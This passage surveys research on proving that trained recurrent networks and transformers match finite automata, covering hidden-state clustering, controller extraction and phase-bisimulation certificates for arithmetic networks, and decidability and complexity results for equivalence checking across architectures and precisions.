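In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) measured how often trained networks form useful clusters of hidden vectors. They call the assumption that networks do this the clustering hypothesis. They trained four types of recurrent network on 59 regular languages and kept the 1,350 networks with at least 80% accuracy. They labelled each network's hidden vectors with the states of the correct minimal automaton and counted a clustering as perfect if no cluster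 mixed vectors from different states.

| Method | Perfect results out of 1,350 |
|---|---|
| k-means, as many clusters as states | 49 |
| k-means, eight times as many clusters | 783 |
| Mean shift, finest setting | 1,331 |
| Logistic regression, trained on the correct states | 1,235 |

K-means divides the vectors into a chosen number of clusters, while mean shift looks for places where they are dense. Mean shift's near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks because it produced up to 1,500 clusters from samples of roughly 2,500 vectors, and clusters that small hardly group anything. Logistic regression shows that flat boundaries can usually separate the states, but it was trained on the correct states. More accurate networks tended to have cleaner clusters. On context-free languages, however, k-means with the larger number of clusters was perfect for at most 2.6% of networks, and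 more accurate networks did no better.

One automaton state often corresponds to several clusters of hidden vectors. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* that networks built by hand from an automaton, with tanh units close to −1 or 1, have one cluster for each transition. The first memory cell is similar because each of its two regions receives three different intervals of new values. A search for regions should therefore allow several boxes per state.

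Clusters can provide good candidate regions, but no information about vectors outside the sample. On strings of up to 15 symbols, the forgetful memory cell produces a number above 0.1 whenever the stored bit is 1 and below −0.1 whenever it is 0. A boundary at 0 separates the two groups perfectly, and the automaton read off from them is exactly the target. However, the hold check on the region for One still fails, and the network gives the wrong output on a set symbol followed by 38 holds.

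## What has been proved about networks that were trained rather than built?

Papazov and colleagues provide the fullest example so far of going from training to a certificate. They trained small networks to do arithmetic and to simulate other machines, extracted eight finite-state controllers from them, and proved that each controller matches its target on valid inputs of every length. Equivalence for the trained networks still depends on assumptions that experiments support but do not prove.

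### A controller on an unbounded grid

A machine with finitely many states can't store arbitrarily long numbers, so here the memory is outside the controller, on an unbounded grid of cells. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves or stops. At every step, the network has to write the same symbol and make the same move as the expert, a finite-state transducer that Papazov and colleagues wrote by hand. For arithmetic, the expert follows the schoolbook methods.

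The training data are recorded runs of the expert. They show every symbol read, every symbol written and every move, but not the expert's states, so the network has to develop its own. The main type of network is the differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST). It has three matrices, A, B and C, for each symbol x, and computes

hₜ = A[xₜ]hₜ₋₁, with scores B[xₜ]hₜ₋₁ for symbols and C[xₜ]hₜ₋₁ for moves.

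It picks the symbol and the move with the highest scores. The table shows the training data and the longest tests.

| Task | Expert's states | Parameters | Recorded runs | Longest training inputs | Longest tests | Networks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
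| Binary multiplication | 32 | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |
| Universal simulation | 15 | 4,335 | 75 to 225 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols | 3 of 6 |

In universal simulation, the grid holds the description of a Turing machine (a finite-state machine with an unlimited tape) along with its input, and the controller must carry out the machine's steps. Training used five such machines, and the tests added five new ones.

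To pass, a network had to match the expert at every step on ten random inputs of the tested length. For arithmetic, it also had to do so on repeated-digit numbers. An earlier network called the Neural GPU had done well on random binary numbers but failed on repeated-digit ones. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps.

A 2025 workshop version of the work, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, reported error-free results on inputs thousands of times longer than the training examples. Test results like these are strong evidence but not proof, so the later paper adds proofs.

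Any such proof applies to one saved set of weights, not to the training method. In one binary-addition run, the network passed the random 5,000-digit tests after 200,000 updates, reached only 1,258 digits after 300,000, and passed again after 400,000.

### Grouping nearby hidden vectors

Papazov and colleagues extract controllers in two ways. The first, metric extraction, works on ordinary DFSTs and does not use the expert's states.

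1. Run the network on sample inputs. At each step, record the hidden vector, the symbol read, the action and the next hidden vector.
2. Link any two hidden vectors whose distance is at most ε. Each connected group becomes a state.
3. If two vectors in one group respond to the same symbol with different actions, halve ε and go back to step 2.
4. If the same symbol leads from one group to several groups, merge those groups and repeat step 3.
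5. When no conflicts remain, minimise the result with Hopcroft's algorithm.

Steps 3 and 4 ensure that the extracted machine is deterministic and reproduces every recorded run. They don't make the groups tight, because a chain of short links can join vectors that are far apart. They also leave a group's transition on a symbol undefined if that symbol never followed any of the group's vectors in the sample.

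| Task | Sample runs | Final ε | States before minimising | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 100 | 0.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 0.125 | 70 | 61 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 0.5 | 52 | 52 |
| Decimal multiplication | 2,000 | 0.25 | 195 | 182 |
| Universal simulation | 100 | 0.5 | 49 | 44 |

The minimised controllers are still much larger than the experts. One reason is that this minimisation merges two states only if they are also missing the same transitions. In binary addition, for example, the expert uses one state to scan to the right. The extracted controller uses three, whose transitions never conflict but were observed on different symbols.

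### Sharpening probabilities

The second route, annealing, needs a variant called the Softmax DFST. Its hidden vector starts as a probability distribution over states, and each column of its matrices is a distribution over next states, symbols or moves. If every distribution put all its probability on one entry, the network would be an ordinary finite-state machine.

Training continues for 5,000 updates with an added penalty that pushes the network towards this form. For a distribution p, the penalty is 1 − Σpᵢ². It is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0 for (1, 0). The penalty's weight grows from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ over these updates. By the end, the largest entry in every column exceeds 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the arithmetic networks and 1 − 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the universal one.

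Taking the largest entry in each column then gives the controller. After minimisation it has 17 states for binary addition, 52 for binary multiplication and 28 for universal simulation. Unlike the metric controllers, it has a transition for every symbol in every state. There is no annealed controller for decimal arithmetic, because Softmax DFSTs failed to fit even very small decimal training sets.

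### A bisimulation for valid inputs only

An ordinary bisimulation check would reject some of these controllers. For example, if the first symbol is a blank, the binary-addition expert stops but the annealed controller moves left, even though an addition never starts with a blank. The controller has to agree with the expert only on the sequences of symbols that valid inputs can produce, and those sequences depend on what the controller has already written on the grid.

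Papazov and colleagues handle this by dividing the expert's run into phases. A phase consists of an expert state and some context, such as "the first cell after the plus sign". Each phase i has one expert state gᵢ, a set Qᵢ of controller states, and a list of permitted symbols, each with a next phase. Their phase-simulation lemma has four conditions.

1. The two start states belong to the first phase.
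2. For every phase i, every permitted symbol and every controller state in Qᵢ, the expert and the controller write the same symbol, make the same move and go to states of the same next phase.
3. Both stop exactly when they enter a final phase.
4. Every valid run of the expert follows the phases and permitted symbols.

If these conditions hold, the two machines take the same actions on every valid input. They start on identical grids and read the same symbol, so by condition 2 they take the same action. Their grids and positions therefore stay identical, and they read the same symbol again. Conditions 1 to 3 are those of a bisimulation, except that condition 2 covers only permitted symbols. Condition 4 justifies leaving out the other symbols.

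In binary addition, for example, the expert keeps a running total in place of the first number and puts a marker in the row below, under the digit it is working on. It erases the last digit of the second number, carries that digit along the lower row to the marker, moves up and adds it to the total. Then it moves the marker one cell to the left and repeats. These steps are seven lines of the certificate for the metric controller.

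| Phase | Symbol read | Expert | Controller | Action of both | Next phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17: add a 1 | 0 | 5 → 7 | 10 → 11 | write 1, down | 21 |
| 17: add a 1 | 1 | 5 → 6 | 10 → 18 | write 0, left | 18 |
| 18: carry | 1 | 6 → 6 | 18 → 18 | write 0, left | 18 |
| 18: carry | 0 | 6 → 7 | 18 → 19 | write 1, down | 19 |
| 18: carry | blank | 6 → 7 | 18 → 20 | write 1, down | 19 |
| 19: return | blank | 7 → 7 | 19 → 20 | leave blank, right | 20 |
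| 19: return | blank | 7 → 7 | 20 → 20 | leave blank, right | 20 |

To add 1 to 11 (3 in decimal), both machines read 1, 1 and a blank in phases 17 and 18, and write 0, 0 and 1, leaving 100 (4 in decimal). They then enter phase 19, where the controller can be in state 19 or 20 depending on how the carry ended, so the certificate checks both states.

The table has no line for a blank in phase 17, and controller state 10 has no transition for one, so the controller would get stuck if it read a blank there. The proof of condition 4 has to rule this out for numbers of every length. It does so using the fact that, at the start of each round, the expert writes a 0 in the cell above the marker if that cell is blank.

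More generally, the proof shows by induction that after k rounds the running total is

A + b₀ + 2b₁ + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹bₖ₋₁,

where A is the first number and b₀, b₁ and so on are the digits of the second, starting from the right. It also tracks the positions of the marker and the remaining digits, which determine the symbols that each phase can meet. When the second number runs out of digits, the total is the sum.

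### The eight certificates

| Task | Extraction | Controller's states | Phases | State pairs | Local checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | Metric | 22 | 27 | 28 | 50 |
| Binary addition | Annealing | 17 | 27 | 30 | 52 |
| Binary multiplication | Metric | 61 | 67 | 67 | 130 |
| Binary multiplication | Annealing | 52 | 94 | 109 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | Metric | 52 | 59 | 60 | 266 |
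| Decimal multiplication | Metric | 182 | 207 | 208 | 1,509 |
| Universal simulation | Metric | 44 | 92 | 96 | 160 |
| Universal simulation | Annealing | 28 | 91 | 93 | 162 |

Programs verify the 2,530 local checks by looking up transitions. Written proofs establish condition 4, because a finite table can't cover numbers of every length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them.

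The arithmetic certificates cover all non-empty numbers, including pairs of unequal length and numbers with leading zeros. The universal certificates cover every correctly encoded Turing machine with a binary input, although training used only five. When a machine never halts, the expert and the controller agree at every step forever, and the proof doesn't need to determine which machines halt.

The two universal certificates differ when the simulated machine's input is empty. The annealed controller still works, but the metric controller has no transition for a blank at the start and cannot take the first step. Every run in the sample used for metric extraction had a five-symbol input, so none began with a blank. The trained network would still take some step, because it computes scores for every symbol. A theorem about the extracted controller is therefore not automatically a theorem about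 the network.

### From the annealed controller to its network

For the annealed networks, the missing step is a bound on how far the hidden vector can be from its ideal value. When the extracted controller is in state q, the ideal vector has a 1 for q and 0 everywhere else. Leakage is the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and ideal vectors. Papazov and colleagues assume that leakage is at most some ε at every step on every valid input (this ε is unrelated to the distance in metric extraction).

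Let μ be the smallest margin by which the correct symbol or move wins when the hidden vector is ideal. The score of an action a is the sum of Pₐⱼhⱼ over all states j, where Pₐⱼ is the probability that state j gives to a. If the hidden vector moves away from the ideal, the gap between actions a and b changes by the sum of (Pₐⱼ − P_bⱼ) times the deviation in entry j. Each difference of probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the gap changes by at most ε. If rounding changes each score by at most ρ, the gap can shrink by another 2ρ. The correct action therefore still wins if

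ε + 2ρ < μ.

Unlike in the rule for exhaustive checks, ε here bounds the total deviation of the hidden vector, not the change in each score.

For example, suppose there are two states and two symbols. State 1 gives the symbols probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, and state 2 reverses them, so μ = 0.96. If the controller should be in state 1 but the hidden vector is (0.9, 0.1), the leakage is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. With ρ = 0.001, the formula guarantees a gap of at least 0.96 − 0.2 − 0.002 = 0.758. The scores before rounding are 0.884 and 0.116, a gap of 0.768, so the bound is nearly tight.

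The induction then works as before. A correct action leaves the correct grid, which supplies the correct next symbol. The hard part is showing that leakage stays below ε forever, which the sharp columns alone don't ensure. If a fraction of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ leaks from the correct state at every step and never returns, then even in exact arithmetic half the probability has gone after about 5.8 million steps, and the guarantee fails. This is too few steps to add two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 1s, which takes 50 million.

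In practice some of the leakage returns, because different states can lead to the same next state. For example, reading a 0 takes eight of the minimised addition controller's 17 states to state 4. But a proof would have to show that this happens often enough on every valid input, and nobody has given one for these networks.

Rounding could also close the gap, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds very small probabilities to exactly 0. If every column became exact in this way, and the hardware multiplied 0s and 1s without error, ε and ρ would both be 0 and the network would be the extracted controller. Longer annealing reduced the smaller probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the format can store, but not to 0.

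### Why a plateau is not a proof

Papazov and colleagues assume graph stability for the networks behind the metric controllers: adding any valid runs to the sample, with the same ε, would change at most the names of the states in the extracted graph.

If so, the network matches the graph on every valid input. Suppose we add the network's run on any such input to the sample. The new graph contains that run, because extraction preserves every recorded transition and action. The new graph is the same as the old one, so the old graph already described the run correctly.

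The graph of the universal controller stopped changing after 23 of the 100 sampled runs. This is evidence that the graph is stable, because if the network had many more kinds of hidden state, some of them would probably have appeared in the other 77 runs. Even if those 77 runs were independent random trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that a further run of the same kind has less than about a 4% chance of changing the graph. They were also not an entirely separate test, because the procedure chose ε using all 100 runs.

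The larger problem is that the sample contained only inputs of five symbols, while the assumption covers inputs of every length and computations that never end. An input of a new kind can change the graph immediately, as the empty input would. The other plateaus began at very different points: after 4 of 100 runs for binary addition, 42 of 100 for binary multiplication, 143 of 250 for decimal addition and 1,870 of 2,000 for decimal multiplication. Stopping decimal multiplication at 1,800 runs would have produced a different graph.

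Graph stability could also fail for a network that never makes a mistake. Multiplying a DFST's hidden vector by a positive number multiplies all its scores by the same number, so its choices stay the same. If the vector shrank by one part in a million at each step, it would be almost zero after 50 million steps. Vectors for different states would then come within ε of each other, and the extraction would report a conflict.

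Finally, the assumption applies to only one way of running the network. The extraction multiplied the matrices one after another, while the long tests of ordinary DFSTs multiplied them in parallel, which can produce different rounding. Some of the results are therefore more firmly established than others.

| Object | Agreement with the expert on all valid inputs |
|---|---|
| Five metric controllers | Proved |
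| Three annealed controllers | Proved |
| The networks behind the metric controllers | Follows if graph stability holds |
| The networks behind the annealed controllers | Follows if the leakage bound holds |
| Standard recurrent networks trained on the binary tasks | Tested at up to 5,000 or 1,000 digits |

The assumptions matter when the network itself will be used. Someone who only needs a correct machine can use the extracted controller instead.

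### Networks built from an automaton

Proofs about networks are much easier when the weights are derived from the automaton. To build a parity network, we can represent the state Even as (1, 0) and Odd as (0, 1), then choose a matrix for input 0 that leaves the vector unchanged and a matrix for input 1 that swaps its entries. These weights are the automaton's transition table written as matrices, so it follows immediately that the network is equivalent to the automaton.

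Several recent papers prove or state exact results of this kind. *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines* (2025) turns the transitions of a DFA into successive layers of a feedforward network, which handles strings of finite length. A second paper with the same main title (Dhayalkar, 2025) reuses the same matrices at every step, so one set of weights covers strings of every length, and extends the construction to nondeterministic automata. *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2025) does the same for automata with random transitions. *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2026) adds states that require several paths to all succeed, by raising the threshold at which a neuron switches on.

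All three of Dhayalkar's papers also train such networks. They support their training results with experiments, which show perfect recovery of the correct automaton in the probabilistic and alternating cases and high accuracy in the nondeterministic case. The paper on nondeterministic automata also states that training provably converges to an exact simulator. But training stops after a finite number of updates, so convergence alone would not certify a particular trained network without a check of its final weights.

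The Softmax DFST updates its hidden vector by the same rule as in the probabilistic case. In exact arithmetic, every Softmax DFST, trained or not, therefore tracks the state probabilities of some probabilistic automaton. We cannot infer from this whether the network matches the expert, just as we cannot infer it from the fact that every fixed-precision recurrent network is a finite automaton.

Papazov and colleagues also prove by construction that a DFST with d hidden numbers can reproduce any expert with d states, using only 0s and 1s as weights. Their trained networks don't have to resemble this construction. One with only eight hidden numbers matched the 11-state addition expert in all the 5,000-digit tests, so it can't have used a separate number for each state. In exact arithmetic, any invertible change of coordinates also turns a DFST into another with different weights and identical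 behaviour. A proof about built weights therefore doesn't carry over to trained ones, and the certificates had to start with extraction.

### Other results about trained networks

Some trained networks need no extraction because their domain is finite. The compact proofs for group operations cover networks of this kind, but such proofs don't cover strings of every length.

*BlockCert* (2025) applies certificates to pre-trained transformers. For each block of layers, it constructs an explicit replacement and records how closely the replacement matches the original on a given dataset. A program can recheck this record from the released files. The record covers only approximation on a finite dataset, so it doesn't prove that even one block is equivalent to its replacement.

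In 2025, Back de Luca and colleagues proved a theorem about training itself. As Papazov and colleagues describe it, the theorem shows that training an infinitely wide network leads with high probability to exact execution of instructions. Infinite width is an idealisation that makes training easier to analyse. The network also needs retraining whenever the available memory grows, and the experiments with real networks covered only permutations.

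The closest precedent for a proof about a trained network itself is from 2017, when Cai, Shin and Song trained a recurrent network to add decimal numbers by calling subprograms that call themselves on shorter problems. Because the network starts each call with a fresh hidden state and each subprogram has only finitely many situations to handle, a checker can run the actual network on all of them. Induction over the nested calls then extends the result to numbers of every length. Resetting the hidden state also keeps its errors from building up over millions of steps. However, the training data had to mark where every call began and ended. The recorded runs of Papazov and colleagues don't include these marks.

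## For which kinds of network can equivalence be decided at all?

Each proof described so far covers one particular network or controller. Equivalence is decidable for a kind of network if there is an algorithm that takes any network of that kind and any automaton, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the two are equivalent. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on the architecture and on how precisely the network stores its numbers.

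### Recurrent networks with exact fractions

A recurrent network that stores fractions exactly, however many digits they need, can carry out any computation. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this in the 1990s by storing a stack of bits in one hidden number. We can write the stack as a base-4 fraction, starting from the top, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is then 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To push a bit, the network divides the number by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. The top bit is 0 if the number is below 1/2 and 1 if it is at least 3/4, and the gap between these ranges lets ReLU units read the bit without error. Two stacks can hold the tape of a Turing machine, one for each side of the current cell.

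For any Turing machine M, we can build a network that simulates one more step of M for each symbol it reads, whatever the symbol is. (The actual construction may need a few symbols per step, but the argument still holds.) The network accepts a string if M has halted by the end of it. The target automaton has one state and rejects everything. If M never halts, the network also rejects everything, so the two are equivalent. If M halts after t steps, the network accepts every string of length t or more, so they are not equivalent. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

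The choice of target automaton doesn't matter. For the parity automaton, for example, we can add hidden units that track parity and reverse the network's output once M has halted.

The first results of this kind were about language models. In 2018, Yining Chen, Sorcha Gilroy and others proved that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent language models with ReLU units give every string the same probability. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) shows that the problem remains undecidable when one of the models is replaced with a probabilistic automaton that has only one state. At each step, the automaton either stops or writes another *a*, each with probability 1/2. The network simulates a machine and does the same as the automaton until that machine halts, when the probability of another *a* changes to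 2/3. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts. No algorithm can compute any distance between such a network and an automaton either, because the distance is 0 exactly when they are equivalent.

Bollig proves undecidability in another way, using Post's correspondence problem. The problem is to decide, given two numbered lists of words, whether some sequence of numbers spells the same text from both lists. A two-state probabilistic automaton can turn a text of 0s and 1s into a number p, the probability of being in its second state. It starts with p = 0, halves p on each symbol, and then adds 1/2 if the symbol is a 1. After 110, p is 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, the text read backwards. If every word starts with a 1, different texts give different numbers. A network can compute p for one list and q for the other, and accept when the score s = (p + 1 − q)/2 equals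 1/2. It then accepts some string exactly when the problem has a solution. If the network must instead accept when its score is at least some threshold, it can use s(1 − s) as the score and 1/4 as the threshold, because s(1 − s) reaches 1/4 only when s = 1/2. So equivalence remains undecidable even if the hidden numbers are always probabilities.

Marzouk and de la Higuera relate such results to Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide whether the language a Turing machine accepts has a given property, unless all such languages have it or none do. The theorem applies in full to networks only if they can continue computing after the input ends. A network that takes one step per symbol always finishes, so some of its properties are easy to decide, such as whether it accepts the string 101.

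### What undecidability means for one network

If equivalence is undecidable for a kind of network, no single algorithm can decide it for every network of that kind. It may still be possible to prove equivalence for a particular network. For example, a bisimulation proves that the halving network is equivalent to the parity automaton in exact arithmetic.

If a network is not equivalent to an automaton, running both on every string in order of length will eventually reveal a difference. Only confirming equivalence is difficult, because a search that has found no difference so far might still find one on the next string.

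Certificates can't fill this gap completely. If every equivalent pair had a certificate that a program could check, we could alternate between testing strings and checking candidate certificates. One of the two searches would always succeed, so equivalence would be decidable, which it isn't for these networks. Therefore, for any reliable certificate format, some network is equivalent to its target but has no certificate in that format.

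Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable, but the problem can still be hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that comparing a network with a probabilistic automaton on all strings up to length m is EXP-hard, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. The description gives m in binary, so a limit of a million takes only 20 digits, but checking all strings up to that length can take a million steps even when the alphabet has one symbol. The result doesn't imply that checking strings up to length 20 is hard.

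They also found a weaker comparison that is decidable when a language model's probabilities add up to 1. To find out whether any string's two probabilities differ by more than c, the checker runs strings through the network and the automaton until those strings account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in each. No remaining string can then have a probability above c in either. With c = 0.001, the one-state automaton reaches this point after ten strings. But a model can pass and still be wrong about every long string, because each long string is so unlikely.

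### Fixed precision makes recurrent networks decidable

At fixed precision, a recurrent network has finitely many states (at most 2ᵇᴰ for D hidden units of b bits each), so a search for a bisimulation always finishes and equivalence is decidable. The earlier undecidability result depends on unlimited precision, because the simulated stack needs two more binary digits for every bit pushed. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for only 12 entries. With limited stacks, the network can simulate only machines with limited memory, and we can decide whether such a machine halts by running it until it halts or repeats a configuration.

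The search doesn't need much memory. A procedure that guesses a distinguishing string one symbol at a time only has to store the current hidden vector, the automaton's state and a step counter. Savitch's theorem (1970) converts this guessing procedure into an ordinary algorithm that uses roughly the square of that memory. However, the running time can still grow exponentially with the number of bits in the hidden state. The universal controller trained by Papazov and colleagues has a 480-bit hidden state, and no computer could finish the search in the worst case for that size, though the search finishes at once on a network that reaches only three hidden vectors.

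Some comparisons are hard even at low precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a neural language model and a probabilistic automaton assign some string, up to a given length, probabilities that differ by more than a threshold c. This holds even when the network needs only 2 bits per number. The network in their proof gives all strings of the same length the same probability, so the difficulty comes from the automaton, whose many possible paths encode a logic puzzle. The proof does not apply to a deterministic automaton, which has only one path per string.

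### Hard and soft attention

A transformer's state grows with its input, so fixed precision doesn't turn it into a finite automaton in the same direct way. What a checker can decide depends on the kind of attention, the step in which each position collects information from other positions. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of positions. With soft attention, the usual kind, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and each position receives a weighted average of what the positions hold. With hard attention, it receives only what the highest-scoring position holds. If several positions tie, unique-hard attention takes the leftmost or the rightmost, while average-hard attention averages them.

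Precision matters because attention can average over many positions. If a transformer attends equally to n positions, each has weight 1/n, and the average gives the fraction of those positions that hold a 1. Distinguishing these fractions takes a number of bits that grows with log n. With a fixed number of bits, the transformer loses this information on long strings. For example, if the smallest positive number it can represent is 2⁻¹⁰, a weight of 1/n rounds to 0 once n exceeds 2,048. Unique-hard attention avoids this problem because it copies one vector instead of averaging.

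Two kinds of transformer are known never to be equivalent to the parity automaton. Unique-hard-attention transformers that get position information only from masks (rules for which positions may attend to which) recognize exactly the star-free languages, which are roughly the regular languages that don't require counting modulo a number. Parity is not star-free, so these transformers cannot recognize it, however well they do on short strings. Softmax transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings cannot recognize it either, because they recognize only some of the star-free languages.

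### Why hard-attention transformers are so hard to compare

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two unique-hard-attention transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can therefore decide equivalence using memory exponential in the transformers' size, but no algorithm can avoid exponential memory use in the worst case. The problem is just as hard when one of the transformers is replaced by an automaton that rejects every input.

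The proof uses strings that describe a grid of tiles, row by row. Each cell has a column number in binary, a tile and a separator. With four columns, a string might begin

00A#01B#10C#11D#00E#01F#

so that E is directly above A. Neighbouring tiles have to match along their shared edge. To compare E with A, the transformer must find the most recent cell with the same column number. Attention can do this by giving each earlier cell one point per matching bit and taking the rightmost of the top scorers. With N-bit column numbers, a transformer of moderate size (polynomial in N) can check a grid with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows.

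Each row can record the tape of a Turing machine with 2ᴺ cells, and the next row can record the tape one step later. The transformer then accepts a string exactly when the string describes a complete, successful run of the machine. Deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one string therefore requires deciding whether a machine with exponentially large memory has a successful run.

Such runs can be extremely long. A machine that counts up in binary on 2ⁿ cells takes at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. For n = 10, the shortest string that the transformer accepts has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. On all shorter strings, the transformer gives the same answer as the automaton that rejects everything.

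Equivalence is still decidable for transformers with hard attention, even when they use exact fractions. A recurrent network's numbers can gain digits indefinitely because it applies its update once per symbol, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and hard attention only copies vectors between positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the transformer's numbers therefore never need more than polynomially many bits. This lets them translate the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes strings with operators such as "since" and "until". The formula can be exponentially larger than the transformer, and known methods can check it using memory polynomial in the formula's size.

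The ability to find the most recent match is important for this hardness. If every layer looks backwards but breaks ties to the left, deciding whether the transformer accepts anything is in NEXP, a class believed to be smaller. The hardness proof also needs transformers that contain huge counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode them. They say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact transformers. The theorem therefore does not show that a transformer trained on a simple task is hard to check.

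Sälzer and colleagues (2026) showed that verification is undecidable for both average-hard and softmax attention if the precision is finite but has no fixed limit, even without positional encodings.

### Two layers that count

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves undecidability for a more restricted class, C-RASP programs. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count how often a condition has held so far and compare the counts. These programs recognize the same languages as transformers that use a fixed number of bits outside attention and about log n bits inside it.

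The proof turns polynomial equations into languages. The number of x's in a string stands for the value of the variable x, and likewise for y and z. For x + y = z, a program only has to compare counts. Multiplication takes more work. With capital letters as helper symbols, the equation 3 × 2 = 6 becomes

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

The spaces are only for readability. There are three x's, two y's and six z's. At each y, the program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at each Y it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. Every block is then as long as the block of x's, so the number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's.

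A program can represent any polynomial equation in whole numbers by joining such strings and checking that each variable has the same count throughout. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has a solution, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Programs of depth two are enough, so equivalence with the automaton that rejects every string is undecidable even for two-layer transformers of this kind.

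A deployed transformer has fixed precision inside attention too, and Yang and colleagues show that equivalence is then decidable. This may make little practical difference, because single precision can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. On inputs of ordinary length, a network could therefore count much as a C-RASP program does, and its limited precision might cause errors only on strings longer than anyone would give it.

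### Decidability and test length

If a checker could compute a sufficient test length from the size of a network, running all strings up to that length would decide equivalence. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) proves the converse, that an algorithm that decides equivalence for a class of machines can be used to compute a sufficient test length. For machines of size c or less, we list all pairs and use the algorithm to discard the equivalent ones. We then run strings on each remaining pair until its outputs differ. Each search must end, and the length of the longest string needed is the test length. The argument assumes that there are finitely many machines of each size and that we can run each of them on any string.

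Even in an undecidable class, for each size there is a length such that testing all strings up to it settles equivalence, because there are only finitely many pairs of networks and automata of that size. But no program can compute this length, or any upper limit on it, for every size. This applies to recurrent networks with exact fractions and to C-RASP.

Unlike the m + n − 2 bound, a bound based on a network's size needs no assumption about the number of states, because the checker has the weights. However, the target automaton must be written as a network of the same class, so checking a transformer, for example, requires another transformer known to match the automaton. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives the most explicit bounds for transformers with several layers. The table compares these bounds with the other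 results.

| Machines compared | Sufficient test length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DFAs with at most c states | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP, restricted form, whole-number constants up to T | of order T² | Chen and colleagues |
| Two-layer C-RASP, restricted form, K heads | T to a power of order K | Chen and colleagues |
| C-RASP in general, two or more layers | no computable bound | Yang and colleagues |
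| Softmax transformers, fixed precision throughout | exponential in size | Yang and colleagues |
| The same, without positional encodings | explicit formulas | Henry and colleagues |
| Unique-hard-attention transformers | doubly exponential in size | follows from Bergsträßer and colleagues |

A one-layer program of the restricted form counts the 1s in a string of length n and accepts if

a × (number of 1s) − b × n − d > 0.

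With a = 1,000, b = 999 and d = 1,000, it rejects every string up to length 1,000 and first accepts a string of 1,001 consecutive 1s. Even one counting operation can therefore cause a disagreement that first appears on strings too long to check exhaustively.

Chen and colleagues' two-layer bound is consistent with the undecidability result because their two-layer programs can't use constants in conditions, such as the 4 in "at most 4 more a's than b's". Yang and colleagues prove that this restriction prevents the programs from checking balanced brackets up to a fixed depth of nesting, which is a simple task for C-RASP in general.

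For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues also prove that no bound can be better than exponential in the worst case. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16 bits, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 symbols, so those strings can't distinguish it from an automaton that rejects everything.

### Explicit bounds for fixed-precision transformers

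Henry and colleagues consider softmax transformers in which every number comes from a fixed set of F values and each position can attend only to earlier ones. For two such transformers with L layers, width D, heads of width d and an alphabet of s symbols, they define

C₀ = 2rLDFᵈ⁺¹ + 1  and  C₁ = (rL + s)! / ((rL)! s!),

where r is a constant that depends on the number format. If the two transformers give exactly the same scores on all strings up to the smaller of C₀ and C₁, they give the same scores on every string. (Their formulas also allow the two to differ in size.)

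The proof builds an automaton that reads a string and moves to a special state if the two transformers ever disagree. At fixed precision and without positional encodings, this automaton can stay in a state but can never return to one it has left. Every symbol in a shortest string that leads to disagreement must change the state, because deleting a symbol that didn't would give a shorter string that also leads to disagreement. The string therefore can't be longer than the longest chain of state changes, which C₀ and C₁ both limit.

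The bounds are too large to use for realistic networks. Even if r were only 256, a two-layer transformer over two symbols would have C₁ = 131,841, and an exhaustive check would need to test 2¹³¹⁸⁴² − 1 strings. Better proofs can't lower the bounds very far, because Henry and colleagues show that any general bound of this kind must grow at least in proportion to F, and a 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion values. They suggest that much coarser number formats might give usable bounds.

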